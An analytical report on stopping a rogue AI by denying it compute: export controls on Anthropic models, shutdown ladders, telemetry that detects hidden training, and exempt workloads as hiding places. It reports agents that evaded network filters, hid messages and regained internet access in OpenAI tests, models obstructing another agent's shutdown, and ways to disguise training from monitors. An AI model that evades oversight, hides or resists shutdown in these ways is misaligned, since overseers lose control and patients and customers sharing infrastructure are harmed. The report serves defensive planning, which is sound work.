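The letter gave no reason for the restrictions. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said afterwards that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused the administration's request to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model (Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026)). A senior official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort" after hours of pleading (quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House’s export controls on Anthropic*). The two sides also disagree about how quickly Anthropic responded. In Fox Business's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an official said the company had claimed Amodei was unreachable at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic denied that there was a retreat and said executives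 were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, gave Congress the fullest government account in July. He said the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy Departments, which review applications for export licenses, did not have to approve this kind of letter, and there was no interagency review. Skipping that review saves time, but it also removes a chance for another department to point out that its own staff use the product.

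Anthropic replied on the evening of the order that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws, and that it had exposed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. In later tests, every model Anthropic tried could reproduce the report's one demonstration of an attack, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5 and models from two other developers. If that is right, the order didn't keep foreign nationals from the ability that prompted it, since they could still use those other models.

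Anthropic had a commercial interest in this conclusion. Its tests covered one reported technique, so they don't show what a more skilled attacker could have got from a model that Anthropic itself describes as better than any other at exploiting software flaws. The order stopped people it did not name, but outsiders can't tell whether it was a mistaken trigger or a justified precaution, because the government hasn't published the evaluation that Kessler mentioned.

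### Why Anthropic could not separate the users

Anthropic said the order took effect at once and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". An online account typically shows an email address, a means of payment and the rough location of a connection, which may not distinguish a Canadian in Texas from an American there. Even checking passports would have misclassified some people, because US export rules generally don't count permanent residents as foreign.

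Until then, a provider had little legal reason to collect such information. The Commerce Department had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the opinions were still on the department's website. A bill to extend the department's powers to remote access was pending in Congress.

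Business customers were even harder to sort. Many never log in to Anthropic's website. Instead, their software sends requests to the model with a digital key that identifies the company but not the employee. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, written by lawyers for companies in that position, warns that foreign employees could reach a banned model through internal tools or automated agents that pass their requests along.

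The more employees share a key, the less likely it is that all of them are American. Suppose that 5 percent of the people working at American companies are foreign nationals, spread at random, and that 20 employees share one key. The chance that all 20 are American is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent. With 50 employees, it is about 8 percent. The real percentages will differ, but a provider that had to avoid every violation would have to cut off most shared keys, including many whose users were nearly all American.

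The penalties also encouraged a wide shutdown. Anthropic faced prosecution if it left one foreign national connected, but its standard terms say it owes customers nothing for losses caused by a suspension, as Mondaq points out. A provider in that position has reason to cut off too many people, and lose money and goodwill, rather than risk criminal charges.

Anthropic could tell its models apart because every request names the model it is for, so it shut down two models and left the rest running. A provider can apply a cut-off order only as narrowly as it can distinguish, at the time, what it must stop from what it may leave running.

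The same limit applies to the official with the list of forty machines. If the order said to stop "every machine the agent controls", the cloud provider would have to decide whether to stop each machine whose user it couldn't vouch for. Under threat of prosecution and with minutes to act, it would probably stop them all. An order to stop only the forty listed machines would be easy to carry out exactly, but the official would again bear the risk that the list was incomplete.

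The government's next step fits this explanation. On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter that allowed organizations named in an annex, including their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5 (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). The letter also exempted Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could check customers against the annex, so it no longer had to know anyone's nationality.

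### Who lost access

Nobody has published a count of the people affected or a measurement of the harm. Anthropic said Fable 5 was "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but that figure reflects how many people could use it more than how many relied on it after three days.

Some of those affected would have lost access even if Anthropic had done only what the order required. They included foreign employees of US companies and cyber defenders from partner countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lost access to the two it was evaluating.

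Others lost access only because the company couldn't separate users. For example, parts of the US National Security Agency, whose employees have to be American citizens, lost Mythos 5, according to two anonymous sources in Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). One of them said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions. Although the order cited national security, it apparently deprived parts of the agency of a tool for finding security flaws.

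Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, employs both Canadian developers working in Canada, whom the order targeted, and Americans, whom it did not. Legion sued the government on June 23, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and claiming that it can't regain competitive ground lost during a suspension. The Next Web also reports that the development team could no longer do its job once the models were gone. Anthropic's earlier models remained on sale.

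For some customers, the substitute took over automatically. Cosmic, which sells software for managing websites, reports in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* that it moved its customers' agents from Fable 5 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Greenberg Traurig cautions that a firm may need to review a replacement before using it, for example if it has promised customers that it will process their data in a certain way. Such a review might take days at a bank or hospital, though a website could skip it.

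Outage records are a poor guide to how long the loss lasted. Netlify, which hosts websites, posted a notice on June 13 that requests to Fable 5 were failing and marked it resolved two days later, according to the copy in Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026). Anthropic didn't restore the model for another two weeks, so anyone estimating the harm from such notices would count two days instead of more than 18.

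This case can't be used to estimate the effects of a mass shutdown, because it involved only two models and the machines that had run them kept working. Customers had managed without either model until that Tuesday, so few could have built an essential service around them, and they could return to what they had used the week before. A shutdown of accelerators or a cloud region could remove that fallback too.

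### How the models came back

On June 30 the Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access on July 1. By then it had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. It also blocks more harmless programming requests than before, which is collateral damage too, but much less than losing the model.

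If the classifier was enough to end the emergency, a few weeks' notice might have avoided the shutdown. The government would answer that it couldn't leave the weakness open for that long. Which side is right depends on how dangerous the jailbreak was, which the two sides disagreed about at the start.

It was also unclear what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted. Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked the Commerce Department on June 18 which criteria it would use and who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). Lutnick's second letter cited "significant progress", appropriate safeguards and a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on standards for releases. But Axios found it unclear how the company had addressed the original concerns, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list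 of approved organizations at any time. A hospital waiting for a closed region to reopen would find it hard to plan with that kind of uncertainty, since it has to decide how many extra staff to call in and for how long.

Restoring access was technically simple. Anthropic had not damaged or erased anything, so it avoided the kind of storage repair that delayed Google's London site. But customers who used the models through AWS, Google or Microsoft had to wait for those companies to switch the models back on, and Cosmic left its customers' agents on the older model unless the customers asked to change.

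### Nayara Energy

A cut-off that reaches only its intended target can also do harm that the people who ordered it may not have wanted. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by the Russian state company Rosneft, a few days after the European Union imposed sanctions on the refiner. Neither India nor the United States had sanctioned Nayara, and the company accused Microsoft of acting on its own reading of European law.

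Microsoft could easily identify Nayara's accounts and suspend them without affecting anyone else's, because each corporate customer has its own set. Within Nayara, staff lost their email and Teams messaging whatever they used them for, so someone arranging a fuel delivery in India was cut off along with someone dealing with Rosneft. Nayara turned to an Indian company, Rediff, for email.

Nayara went to the Delhi High Court on July 28, and two days later its lawyer told the court that Microsoft had restored the services, Reuters reported. The outage had lasted about eight days. Its effect on fuel supplies is hard to isolate because the sanctions were also disrupting Nayara's shipping. Here too, substitutes were available and Microsoft's data centers kept running. Nayara could also take its complaint to court, which a hospital might not be able to do in an emergency that lasted only hours.

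### When companies chose what to pause

In August and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their own work after their models had misbehaved in tests. They did so voluntarily, so they could limit the pauses to jobs they knew how to identify. OpenAI paused for two weeks some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for success. It kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and halted external cybersecurity evaluations.

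The recorded effects outside the companies were mostly delays. The halt to external evaluations presumably interrupted outside testers' work, and Reuters reported that OpenAI later shelved the October release of a new model. That was a loss for people who had been waiting for the model, but no hospital could have been depending on it because it had not been released.

OpenAI's pause in September shows how a shutdown can widen. The company stopped a training run after an agent in it got past a network filter on September 20 and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. It then said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. One plausible reason is that it couldn't be sure the weakness was confined to one run. The same doubt leads an official to extend a shutdown from forty machines to a whole region,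 although OpenAI could widen its pause without asking what a stranger was running.

A company that sets its own boundary may also set it too narrowly, to protect a product or a deadline, and outsiders would have little chance to notice. Another reason these pauses are weak evidence about a rogue AI is that the companies were stopping jobs they had started themselves, under their own accounts, and no agent was trying to pass its work off as a paying customer's.

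## Graduated and workload-targeted denial

OpenAI and Anthropic could pause part of their work because they knew what each job was. Some plans for stopping a rogue AI would also restrict computing selectively. Graduated denial restricts compute in steps, from throttling or suspending one account up to cutting a facility's power. Workload-targeted denial stops identified programs, accounts or models while other programs on the same hardware continue. Either approach spares a hospital's programs only if someone can distinguish them from the AI's.

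### Six rungs and three classes

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses in order of escalation, with cutting the power last because it is the least precise and most damaging. The table shows who they think would act at each step and why the step might fail. The last column adds the likely effect on a hospital whose records run in the same data center as the rogue agent.

| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it might fail | Effect on the hospital |
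|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the AI | The developer and the company using the AI | The AI hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough | None |
| 2 | Voluntarily disconnect the AI from the network or revoke its logins | The developer and the cloud provider | The agent has logins that nobody knows about | None, if the logins are only the agent's |
| 3 | Shut down the model | The developer | Copies already run on hardware the developer doesn't control | Loses any tool that uses the model |
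| 4 | Shut down the facility | The data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time | Loses its records |
| 5 | Force others to disconnect the network | Internet carriers, exchanges and the building's operator | One missed connection leaves a way out, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested | Can't reach its records, though they are intact |
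| 6 | Disconnect the site from the grid | The utility, the grid operator or the government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the AI uses compute abroad | Loses its records when the backup power runs out |

In Colgan and colleagues' scenario, the agent's falsified logs and unlisted logins defeat the first two rungs. The third fails because the developer licensed out the underlying model and doesn't control the modified version. Real monitoring is unreliable too. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that Anthropic tested its automated monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. Half of the attacks went undetected in all ten tests, and only eight were detected every time.

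Higher on the ladder, the obstacle is often a lack of authority. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, says in *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* that stopping an AI within one building "could be trivially easy", for example by pulling a plug. But someone must have the right to pull the plug. Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained* reports that in four out of five of the AI incidents where Perez found no usable stop, the missing element was legal rather than technical.

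Having several rungs gives less protection than it seems to, because they can fail together. If each of the first four had a 20 percent chance of failing, independently of the others, all four would fail in only 1 incident in 625. But Colgan and colleagues warn that a capable AI could cause several failures at once, by deceiving or coercing the people who give the orders or by taking over the computers that carry them out. If one login system carries the orders for rungs 2, 3 and 4, an AI that controls it defeats all three, which is another common-cause failure.

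Gruetzemacher's three severity classes measure how much infrastructure a response disrupts, while the ladder mainly describes who has to act and how. His lowest class covers the disruption of at most one data center, so it includes every rung that officials apply to a single building, even cutting the building's power. A rung's number is therefore a poor guide to collateral damage.

Gruetzemacher also separates accidental incidents, such as many AI systems triggering one another, from adversarial ones, in which an AI works against its operators. For accidents, he recommends circuit breakers that act automatically and reset quickly, like those that halt stock trading after a sharp fall. For an adversarial AI, he recommends escalating in steps. Progressively more senior officials authorize each step and keep it in place until they have verified that the AI is contained.

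### Narrower measures

Much of the ladder consists of switching something off completely, but providers have finer controls. NDTV Profit's *AI 'Kill Switch'*, relaying a Bloomberg report, lists blocking users, revoking network access, stopping communication between servers, and reducing or freezing compute. The table compares six measures, with rough estimates of speed for a provider that has prepared and whose control plane still works.

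| Measure | What someone must know first | Speed | Reversibility | Likely collateral damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend an account | Which accounts the AI uses | Seconds to minutes | Easy, if the provider keeps the data | People who rely on that customer |
| Stop one model | Which model the AI uses and where copies run | Minutes at one host, days if copies are scattered | Easy, if the developer keeps the files | Everyone who uses the model |
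| Throttle | Roughly which accounts or machines to slow | Seconds | Almost immediate | Slow service, and errors in programs with time limits |
| Limit network traffic | Which machines to limit and what traffic their other users need | Seconds to minutes | Easy, though some transfers must start again | Slow or lost connections |
| Freeze a machine | Which machine the AI is on | Seconds to pause, minutes to copy the memory | Good after a short pause, worse after a long one | Every program on that machine |
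| Move a service to a backup | Which services depend on whatever is about to stop | Seconds if automatic, days if staff must test it | Usually possible, but staff may have to merge records | Missing features, or an overloaded backup |

Suspending an account can stop machines that investigators have missed. If the agent in the opening example started all its machines through one stolen account, suspending that account stops even those missing from the official's list of forty. The suspension also stops the legitimate work of the customer whose login the agent stole. The provider has to cancel open sessions too, because blocking new logins doesn't end them.

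Some products can stop activity without shutting down a whole account. MuleSoft, which Salesforce owns, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and then block the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft claims the halt order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but the product probably cannot block a credential that nobody has found.

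Stopping one model may not stop an agent, because the program that carries out the model's requests can call a different model. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor quoted in *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, calls this program the harness and thinks a shutdown has to target it. He adds that the harness can be as short as 20 or 30 lines of code and can run across several computers.

Throttling an account requires less certainty than shutting it off, because a customer slowed by mistake still has some service. But if a provider cut an account to 1 percent of its normal speed, a login check that usually takes one second would take 100, and most programs would time out before it finished. A throttle that severe could amount to a shutdown for a hospital.

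A network limit works best against an AI that has to move its own model. Copying a one-terabyte model takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second and more than nine days at 10 megabits per second. At the lower speed, a hospital could still send text records, but a 500-megabyte scan would take nearly seven minutes. The AI could still send text too, including the few lines of code in its harness.

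A provider freezes a virtual machine by giving it no processor time while leaving its memory unchanged. Investigators can then examine what the AI was doing, which might be impossible after a power cut. If the alarm was false, the program continues from where it stopped. Copying a terabyte of memory at 2 gigabytes per second takes about eight minutes, and the provider has to save an accelerator's own memory separately. A long freeze is harder to undo because other computers may treat a frozen hospital database as dead and start a replacement. If the original then resumes, staff may have two conflicting sets of records.

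Moving a service to a backup reduces the harm of stopping the AI, though it doesn't stop the AI itself. A hospital could move its record-summary tool to an earlier model before the developer withdraws the current one, but the earlier model might share the fault. When OpenAI stopped the model behind the Hugging Face breach, it also stopped models derived from that model. An unrelated model would be a safer backup, though it would need more testing.

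### What OpenAI stopped in July 2026

OpenAI's first targeted response to that breach failed. Agents in separate tests had been leaving one another messages in Artifactory, an internal service that supplies software packages, and their activity overloaded it on July 4. Security staff, who didn't yet understand what the agents were doing, blocked one way of gaining extra privileges, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the completed rebuild to July 8. On the same day, the agents created a new message board and regained internet access. OpenAI had closed the routes the agents had used but had resumed the tests they were running in.

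OpenAI stopped the tests after another alert on July 19. According to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, in the first hours of July 20 responders shut down six groups of programs that the agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts. OpenAI initially denied outbound network access to every workload on the affected research service, including those not involved in the incident. By July 23 staff reported that they had shut down all workloads involving the responsible family of models. On July 29 they shut down another version they had missed from the same family.

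OpenAI owned the models and had access to its own records, yet its first count was incomplete. An official asking a cloud provider to find a stranger's agent would probably do worse. The collateral damage fell mostly on OpenAI's own research, which is a strong reason to try such measures before closing a region. OpenAI is now building tools that halt tests across the company by type of workload, agent or task, so that responders don't have to find each test separately.

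### Recognizing a workload from outside

If account records are missing or false, a provider could try to recognize a workload from its physical effects. During training, thousands of accelerators typically compute together and then exchange results about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. During inference, when a finished model answers requests, power use varies irregularly as requests arrive. Barnett and colleagues rated data-center monitoring and restriction as technologically ready in 2025, but rated methods that depend on special chip features or software as lacking working prototypes.

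The largest of these experiments used readings that NVIDIA chips already provide. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine measurements every second, including power, temperature and memory use, during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. Their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. It missed about 1.1 percent of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the others. At that rate, a provider that automatically stopped every flagged job would stop 30,600 of every million jobs that involved no training.

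Most of the stopped jobs would also not be forbidden training. Suppose a million jobs include 1,000 forbidden training runs. The classifier would catch about 989 of them and flag about 30,570 other jobs, so only 3 percent of the stopped jobs would be forbidden training. In the experiment, 97 percent of flagged runs were training, but training made up 62 percent of all runs. Rahman and Tajdari note that users can adjust the threshold. A regulator looking for secret training might accept more false alarms, while a cloud provider would want fewer and would miss more training.

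Accuracy also depends on the hardware. When the classifier was trained only on data from one type of consumer chip, its accuracy on data center chips was often below 50%. A provider that installed new accelerators without retesting its classifier could therefore stop permitted jobs or miss forbidden ones.

A sensor outside the chip does not rely on readings that the operator controls. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for language models it had not seen. Its performance on other chips is unknown, and someone would have to install and guard the probes.

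A meter on a whole building would be easier to install. Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested this approach on simulated power records in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). Their method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. There are 288 five-minute periods in a day, so a system that acted on every alarm would act wrongly about three times a day at a site doing no large training. Other work with a similar pattern of power use also sets off the detector. Ansari points out that power use alone can't separate AI training from climate simulation or financial modeling, and cites classifiers that reached 95 percent accuracy by adding network and chip data.

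*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests a different comparison, in which an inspector reads a program's code while recording the chips' power use, then later checks only whether the power use still matches the recording. This could let a hospital's scan-reading tool keep running without repeated inspections. But a software update might change the tool's power use and set off a false alarm.

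These results are less useful against an escaped AI than their accuracy suggests, because the experiments mostly separate training from other work. A rogue agent using a finished model and the hospital's scan-reading tool are both doing inference, so even a perfect classifier would put them in the same category. It would also flag both lawful and forbidden training. Gargiulo and Kulp's method could help a provider spare accelerators doing non-AI work, but it can't show whose instructions an AI model is following.

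### Disguise and encryption

Operators can disguise training by disturbing its usual rhythm or mixing it with other work. Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 families of disguise, each with a classifier trained on the other 19. On average, the classifiers recognized about 92 percent of disguised workloads, but they recognized less than 90 percent for five families and about 43 percent for the hardest. Gargiulo and Kulp's detector caught 48 to 88 percent of training under the most effective of four disguises. Adding a rule designed for that disguise raised this to at least 98 percent, but the rule might not work against a new one.

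Disguising a training run takes extra computing power. Gargiulo and Kulp tested four disguises, which slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. The best disguise in Kimpson and colleagues' simulation required 93 to 267 percent more compute to reach the same result in small-scale training. It hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute periods, but over a full day the detection method still caught at least 87 percent of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per run. A day may be fast enough for treaty inspections, but it is probably too slow for stopping an AI that is copying itself.

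Encryption should make little difference to methods based on power, because power meters measure only the electricity a computer uses. It matters more to a provider that inspects network traffic, because it hides a message's contents, though usually not its size, timing or destination. An agent's encrypted requests to a model may look much like a doctor's. False readings are a greater threat to methods that use chip data. Gargiulo and Kulp warn that an operator who controls the software could invent readings or replay old ones from authorized work.

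Disguise mainly causes missed detections, but it can also increase collateral damage, because a provider that lowers its threshold to catch disguised training will flag more innocent jobs. If the false-positive rate rose from 3.06 to 10 percent, the provider would stop 100,000 of every million innocent jobs instead of 30,600.

### A default that favors stopping

Responders also need a rule for cases they can't settle in time. On June 27, two weeks before the Hugging Face breach, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Axios reports that on-call staff decided there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI has since changed its default for the most severe alerts, and staff should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alarm is false.

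Suppose, as an invented example, that OpenAI staff receive 100 severe alerts, of which 5 are real, and can settle 80 percent of each kind within half an hour. They confirm 4 real alerts and dismiss 76 false ones, leaving 1 real alert and 19 false ones unsettled. Pausing by default would stop the remaining real incident but cause 19 unnecessary pauses, while continuing by default would avoid those pauses but let the incident continue.

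That drawback may be acceptable for a research test, where a pause mostly wastes time and money. It would be much more serious if the same rule applied to a region that contained a hospital. The rule also makes forgery easier, because someone who wanted to stop a service would only have to keep staff uncertain for 30 minutes rather than convince them that an emergency was real.

OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its system surfaces concerning activity, which could bring the total delay before a pause to an hour. It is working on a way to end tests automatically if the people it pages don't respond, and it eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic in severe cases. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, so an hour's delay would have been short enough in that case. But it improved the monitoring knowing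 what had happened, so this doesn't show how well the monitoring would catch something new.

### Whether an AI could escape during the early steps

The main objection to a ladder is that the AI can use the time officials spend on each rung. If each of the first three rungs takes half an hour, including the time to discover that it has failed, officials shut down the facility only after an hour and a half. An AI that can copy itself elsewhere in 20 minutes will have done so during the first rung, whereas an immediate shutdown might have stopped it. A failed early rung may also warn the AI that somebody has noticed it.

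Supporters of graduated denial can reply that its early steps could be automatic and brief. A monitor might freeze a suspect machine within a minute and keep it frozen for 30 minutes while staff investigate. The AI on that machine would then have one minute to escape instead of an hour and a half. If the alarm is false, a few customers lose about half an hour of service, and nobody has to restart a region. No official could obtain and carry out an order to close a whole region within a minute, so the narrow measure may be faster.

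The fast freeze in this reply comes from Gruetzemacher's circuit breakers, which he recommends mainly for accidents. An automatic reset would be dangerous against an adversarial AI, because the AI could wait for it. The freeze would have to start automatically but end only after a person had checked the machine. It would therefore be brief only for false alarms that staff could clear quickly.

Brief interruptions also add up. If a payment firm had ten false freezes a month, each lasting 31 minutes, it would lose more than five hours of service. For outside customers, a moderate throttle or network limit would usually be a better automatic first step than a freeze. Providers could save automatic freezes for research tests and for accounts that already show clear signs of intrusion.

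A fast first step may still be useless if it targets the wrong thing. A network limit can keep a terabyte model from being copied out for days, but a short harness can get out almost at once and call a model elsewhere. Another agent might also interfere with the shutdown. Financial Express describes a study in which Knecht, Schaller and colleagues tested whether AI models would obstruct the shutdown of another agent. The models did so in 38.3 percent of runs with several agents, compared with 8.4 percent of control runs. The tests took place in controlled environments and don't show that agents could prevent a real shutdown. The results suggest stopping cooperating agents together, which is easier to do by shared account or type of test than machine by machine.

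Neither graduated denial nor an immediate shutdown works well if detection comes too late. At OpenAI, an internal team saw an agent gain forbidden internet access in late May, about six weeks before the breach of Hugging Face. The hour or two that graduated denial might add is small compared with those six weeks.

Officials can also prepare the next step while the current one is under way. In the opening case, the provider could suspend the stolen account, freeze the forty machines and limit large outgoing transfers from the site. Meanwhile, the hospital could print its medicine lists and the operator could prepare to shut the building down. If the agent then appeared on a forty-first machine, the official could order the wider shutdown with less delay and less harm to patients than at the start.

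## Exempt workloads as hiding places for a rogue AI

In the opening case, the official could shut down the region but leave the hospital's records running. This exemption would make the records system a protected workload, a service that stays on because stopping it would endanger life or essential functions. A shutdown without exemptions may kill patients, but exemptions give an AI that can guess which services will stay on a reason to get into one of them beforehand.

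A rogue AI may not have to move to hide in an exempt workload. The agent in Colgan and colleagues' scenario already has access to utilities and hospital systems, which would be on almost any list of exemptions.

### Three weaknesses

An exemption list can be wrong. It may leave out a company that patients depend on, such as the one that checks a hospital's logins, or include a service that could stop for a week without hurting anyone.

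A correct list of exempt workloads can still protect software that isn't on it. If a hospital's records share a physical server with a retailer's website, leaving the server on for the hospital also leaves the website on, along with anything hidden in it. The provider can avoid this only by moving the two onto separate servers before the emergency.

An intruder with an administrator's login can run other programs even on a machine used only for hospital records. The intruder might also start new machines in the hospital's name, which the provider would treat as exempt. Verifying the customer's identity would not reveal the intrusion, because the account would belong to the hospital.

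### Why the number of exempt sites matters

Exempt services might use only a small share of a region's computing power. That would limit how much work a hidden AI could do, but it wouldn't make hiding much harder, because an AI needs only one site.

Suppose, for illustration, that each exempt site has a 1 percent chance of harboring the AI, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n sites harbors it is then 1 − 0.99^n, which is about 18 percent for 20 sites and 87 percent for 200. Cutting the number of sites from 200 to 100 would lower the chance to 63 percent, but halving the hardware at each of the 200 sites would not lower it if the AI still fit on what remained. To reach 5 percent with 200 sites, the chance at each site would have to be about 1 in 3,900.

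Infections at real sites would be correlated. Hospitals that use the same login company, for example, might all be compromised or all be clean. For the same average risk per site, this makes it more likely that every site is clean, but if one is infected, others probably are too. An AI that chooses its targets would lower the chance that every site is clean, because it would concentrate on the sites it expected to stay on. The 1 percent figure could then be far too low.

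Exemptions can change both the harm a shutdown does and the loss it prevents, which the earlier decision rule put at 10 and 100 units for a full shutdown. The table assumes that exempting the 20 most urgent sites cuts the harm to 5 units, and that exempting another 180 cuts it only to 4. It also assumes that an AI surviving at an exempt site would cause either half or all of the 100-unit loss.

| Exempt sites | Harm from the shutdown | Average loss prevented, if a survivor causes half | Shut down if the alarm is at least this likely to be real | Average loss prevented, if a survivor causes all | Shut down if the alarm is at least this likely to be real |
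|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100 | 10% | 100 | 10% |
| 20 | 5 | 91 | 5.5% | 82 | 6.1% |
| 200 | 4 | 57 | 7.1% | 13 | 30% |

A short list of exemptions makes it easier to justify a shutdown on weak evidence. Having no exemptions does better on average once the alarm is more than about 55 percent likely to be real if a surviving AI would cause half the loss, or about 27 percent if it would cause all of it. The list of 200 is never the best choice with these figures, because the last 180 exemptions prevent only one more unit of harm and greatly increase the AI's chance of surviving. An official might still refuse to let patients die to prevent a loss that is only probable, and this calculation can't determine whether that refusal would be right.

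### What an AI could do from an exempt site

The harm a surviving AI could do depends on the hardware and network connections it still had. A hospital that uses one server with eight recent accelerators to read scans might have about a terabyte of accelerator memory. That is enough to run one copy of a large trained model, but far too little to train a successor or run thousands of copies. Heavy use would slow the scan reading, which staff might notice. With only general-purpose processors, the AI could run a small model, or a large one very slowly.

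The AI wouldn't have to run during the shutdown. Its files could sit on an exempt storage system until engineers turned the region back on. Officials might then believe the shutdown had worked. Stolen logins could survive the same way and take up almost no space.

An exempt machine's network connection could be more useful to the AI than the hardware. Hospital systems, for example, exchange messages with laboratories, pharmacies and insurers. If those connections stayed open, a short program on an exempt machine could call a model running in a country that had not shut anything down. If they were closed, the AI would have only one site's hardware and data, though it could still do serious harm there by altering records.

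Controlling an exempt service would also give the AI leverage. During a shutdown, the exempt power dispatch or ambulance system might be the only one working, and officials would be reluctant to turn it off even if they suspected something was wrong with it.

### Gas sites missing from the Texas lists

No government has drawn up exemptions for a mass compute shutdown, but electricity companies have long had lists of customers to spare when they must cut demand. In February 2021, extreme cold disabled power stations across Texas. ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, ordered local utilities to cut as much as 20,000 megawatts of demand, and the cuts lasted nearly three days. According to the official inquiry, FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), more than 4.5 million people lost power and at least 210 died during the freeze, most for reasons connected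 with the outages.

The utilities' plans spared hospitals and police stations, but most of the gas production and processing sites that the inquiry surveyed had no such protection. When utilities cut power to those sites during the power shortage, they reduced the supply of gas, which many power stations burned as fuel.

The Texas Tribune's *Paperwork failures worsened Texas blackouts* (2021) reports that Oncor, one of Texas's largest utilities, had 35 gas facilities on its protected list when the storm arrived. Other gas companies had not filled out the application form or didn't know it existed. According to the inquiry, the form excluded "field services", which could have deterred gas producers from applying. Oncor later put the true number of critical gas facilities at 795. The counts at two other utilities rose from 11 to 171 and from 2 to 177, according to a news report reproduced in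 the Cynthia and George Mitchell Foundation's *Texas grapples with gas, grid failure behind winter blackout*.

These omissions made the crisis worse, but probably did not cause most of it. Freezing and bad weather accounted for 58 percent of the fall in gas production, and loss of power for 23.5 percent. The inquiry could not determine how much of that power loss came from the deliberate cuts rather than storm damage. Of the gas-fired generating units that had fuel supply problems, 60 percent had them before the cuts began.

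Texas then nearly exempted too many gas sites. In the fall of 2021, the state's oil and gas regulator, the Railroad Commission, proposed to treat the whole gas supply chain as critical, which would have covered about 6,200 operators unless they obtained exceptions. Four utilities objected in their *Joint Transmission and Distribution Utility Initial Comments* that they had only a limited number of circuits to switch off and could not spare every gas site. They asked for three tiers, with the sites that directly supply power stations at the top. *Critical Natural Gas Guidance* from Texas RE, which monitors the reliability of the Texas grid, uses similar tiers and puts the smallest wells in the lowest one.

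A compute list could also be too short or too long. Planners might protect a hospital but forget the company that handles its logins, then respond to the first bad experience by protecting every supplier. If the list grew from 35 sites to 795, as Oncor's did, the chance of at least one infected site in the invented example would rise from 30 percent to more than 99.9 percent. Dividing the list into tiers would help, since officials could start by exempting only the top tier and add others if the shutdown lasted.

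### Essential sites cut off in Britain

On August 9, 2019, lightning struck a power line in Britain and several generators failed almost at once. An automatic scheme then disconnected more than a million customers to keep the rest of the grid running. The scheme had no list of essential services to exempt. The official review, the Energy Emergencies Executive Committee's *GB power system disruption on 9 August 2019* (2020), found that the grid's rules did not require local network companies to protect essential services and that there was no agreed definition of an essential service. The companies had some choice about whom to disconnect, but the layout of the network largely decided it.

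The scheme cut off two hospitals, Newcastle airport, a water treatment works and some railway equipment. Two more hospitals lost outside power because of their own safety systems. All four hospitals switched to backup power automatically and kept operating. One water company's booster pumps did not switch to backup power, and 3,000 customers had low water pressure. The company reduced that number to about 180 within half an hour. A second airport had backup power within minutes, but a fault in its internal network disrupted check-in and other services for about 50 minutes.

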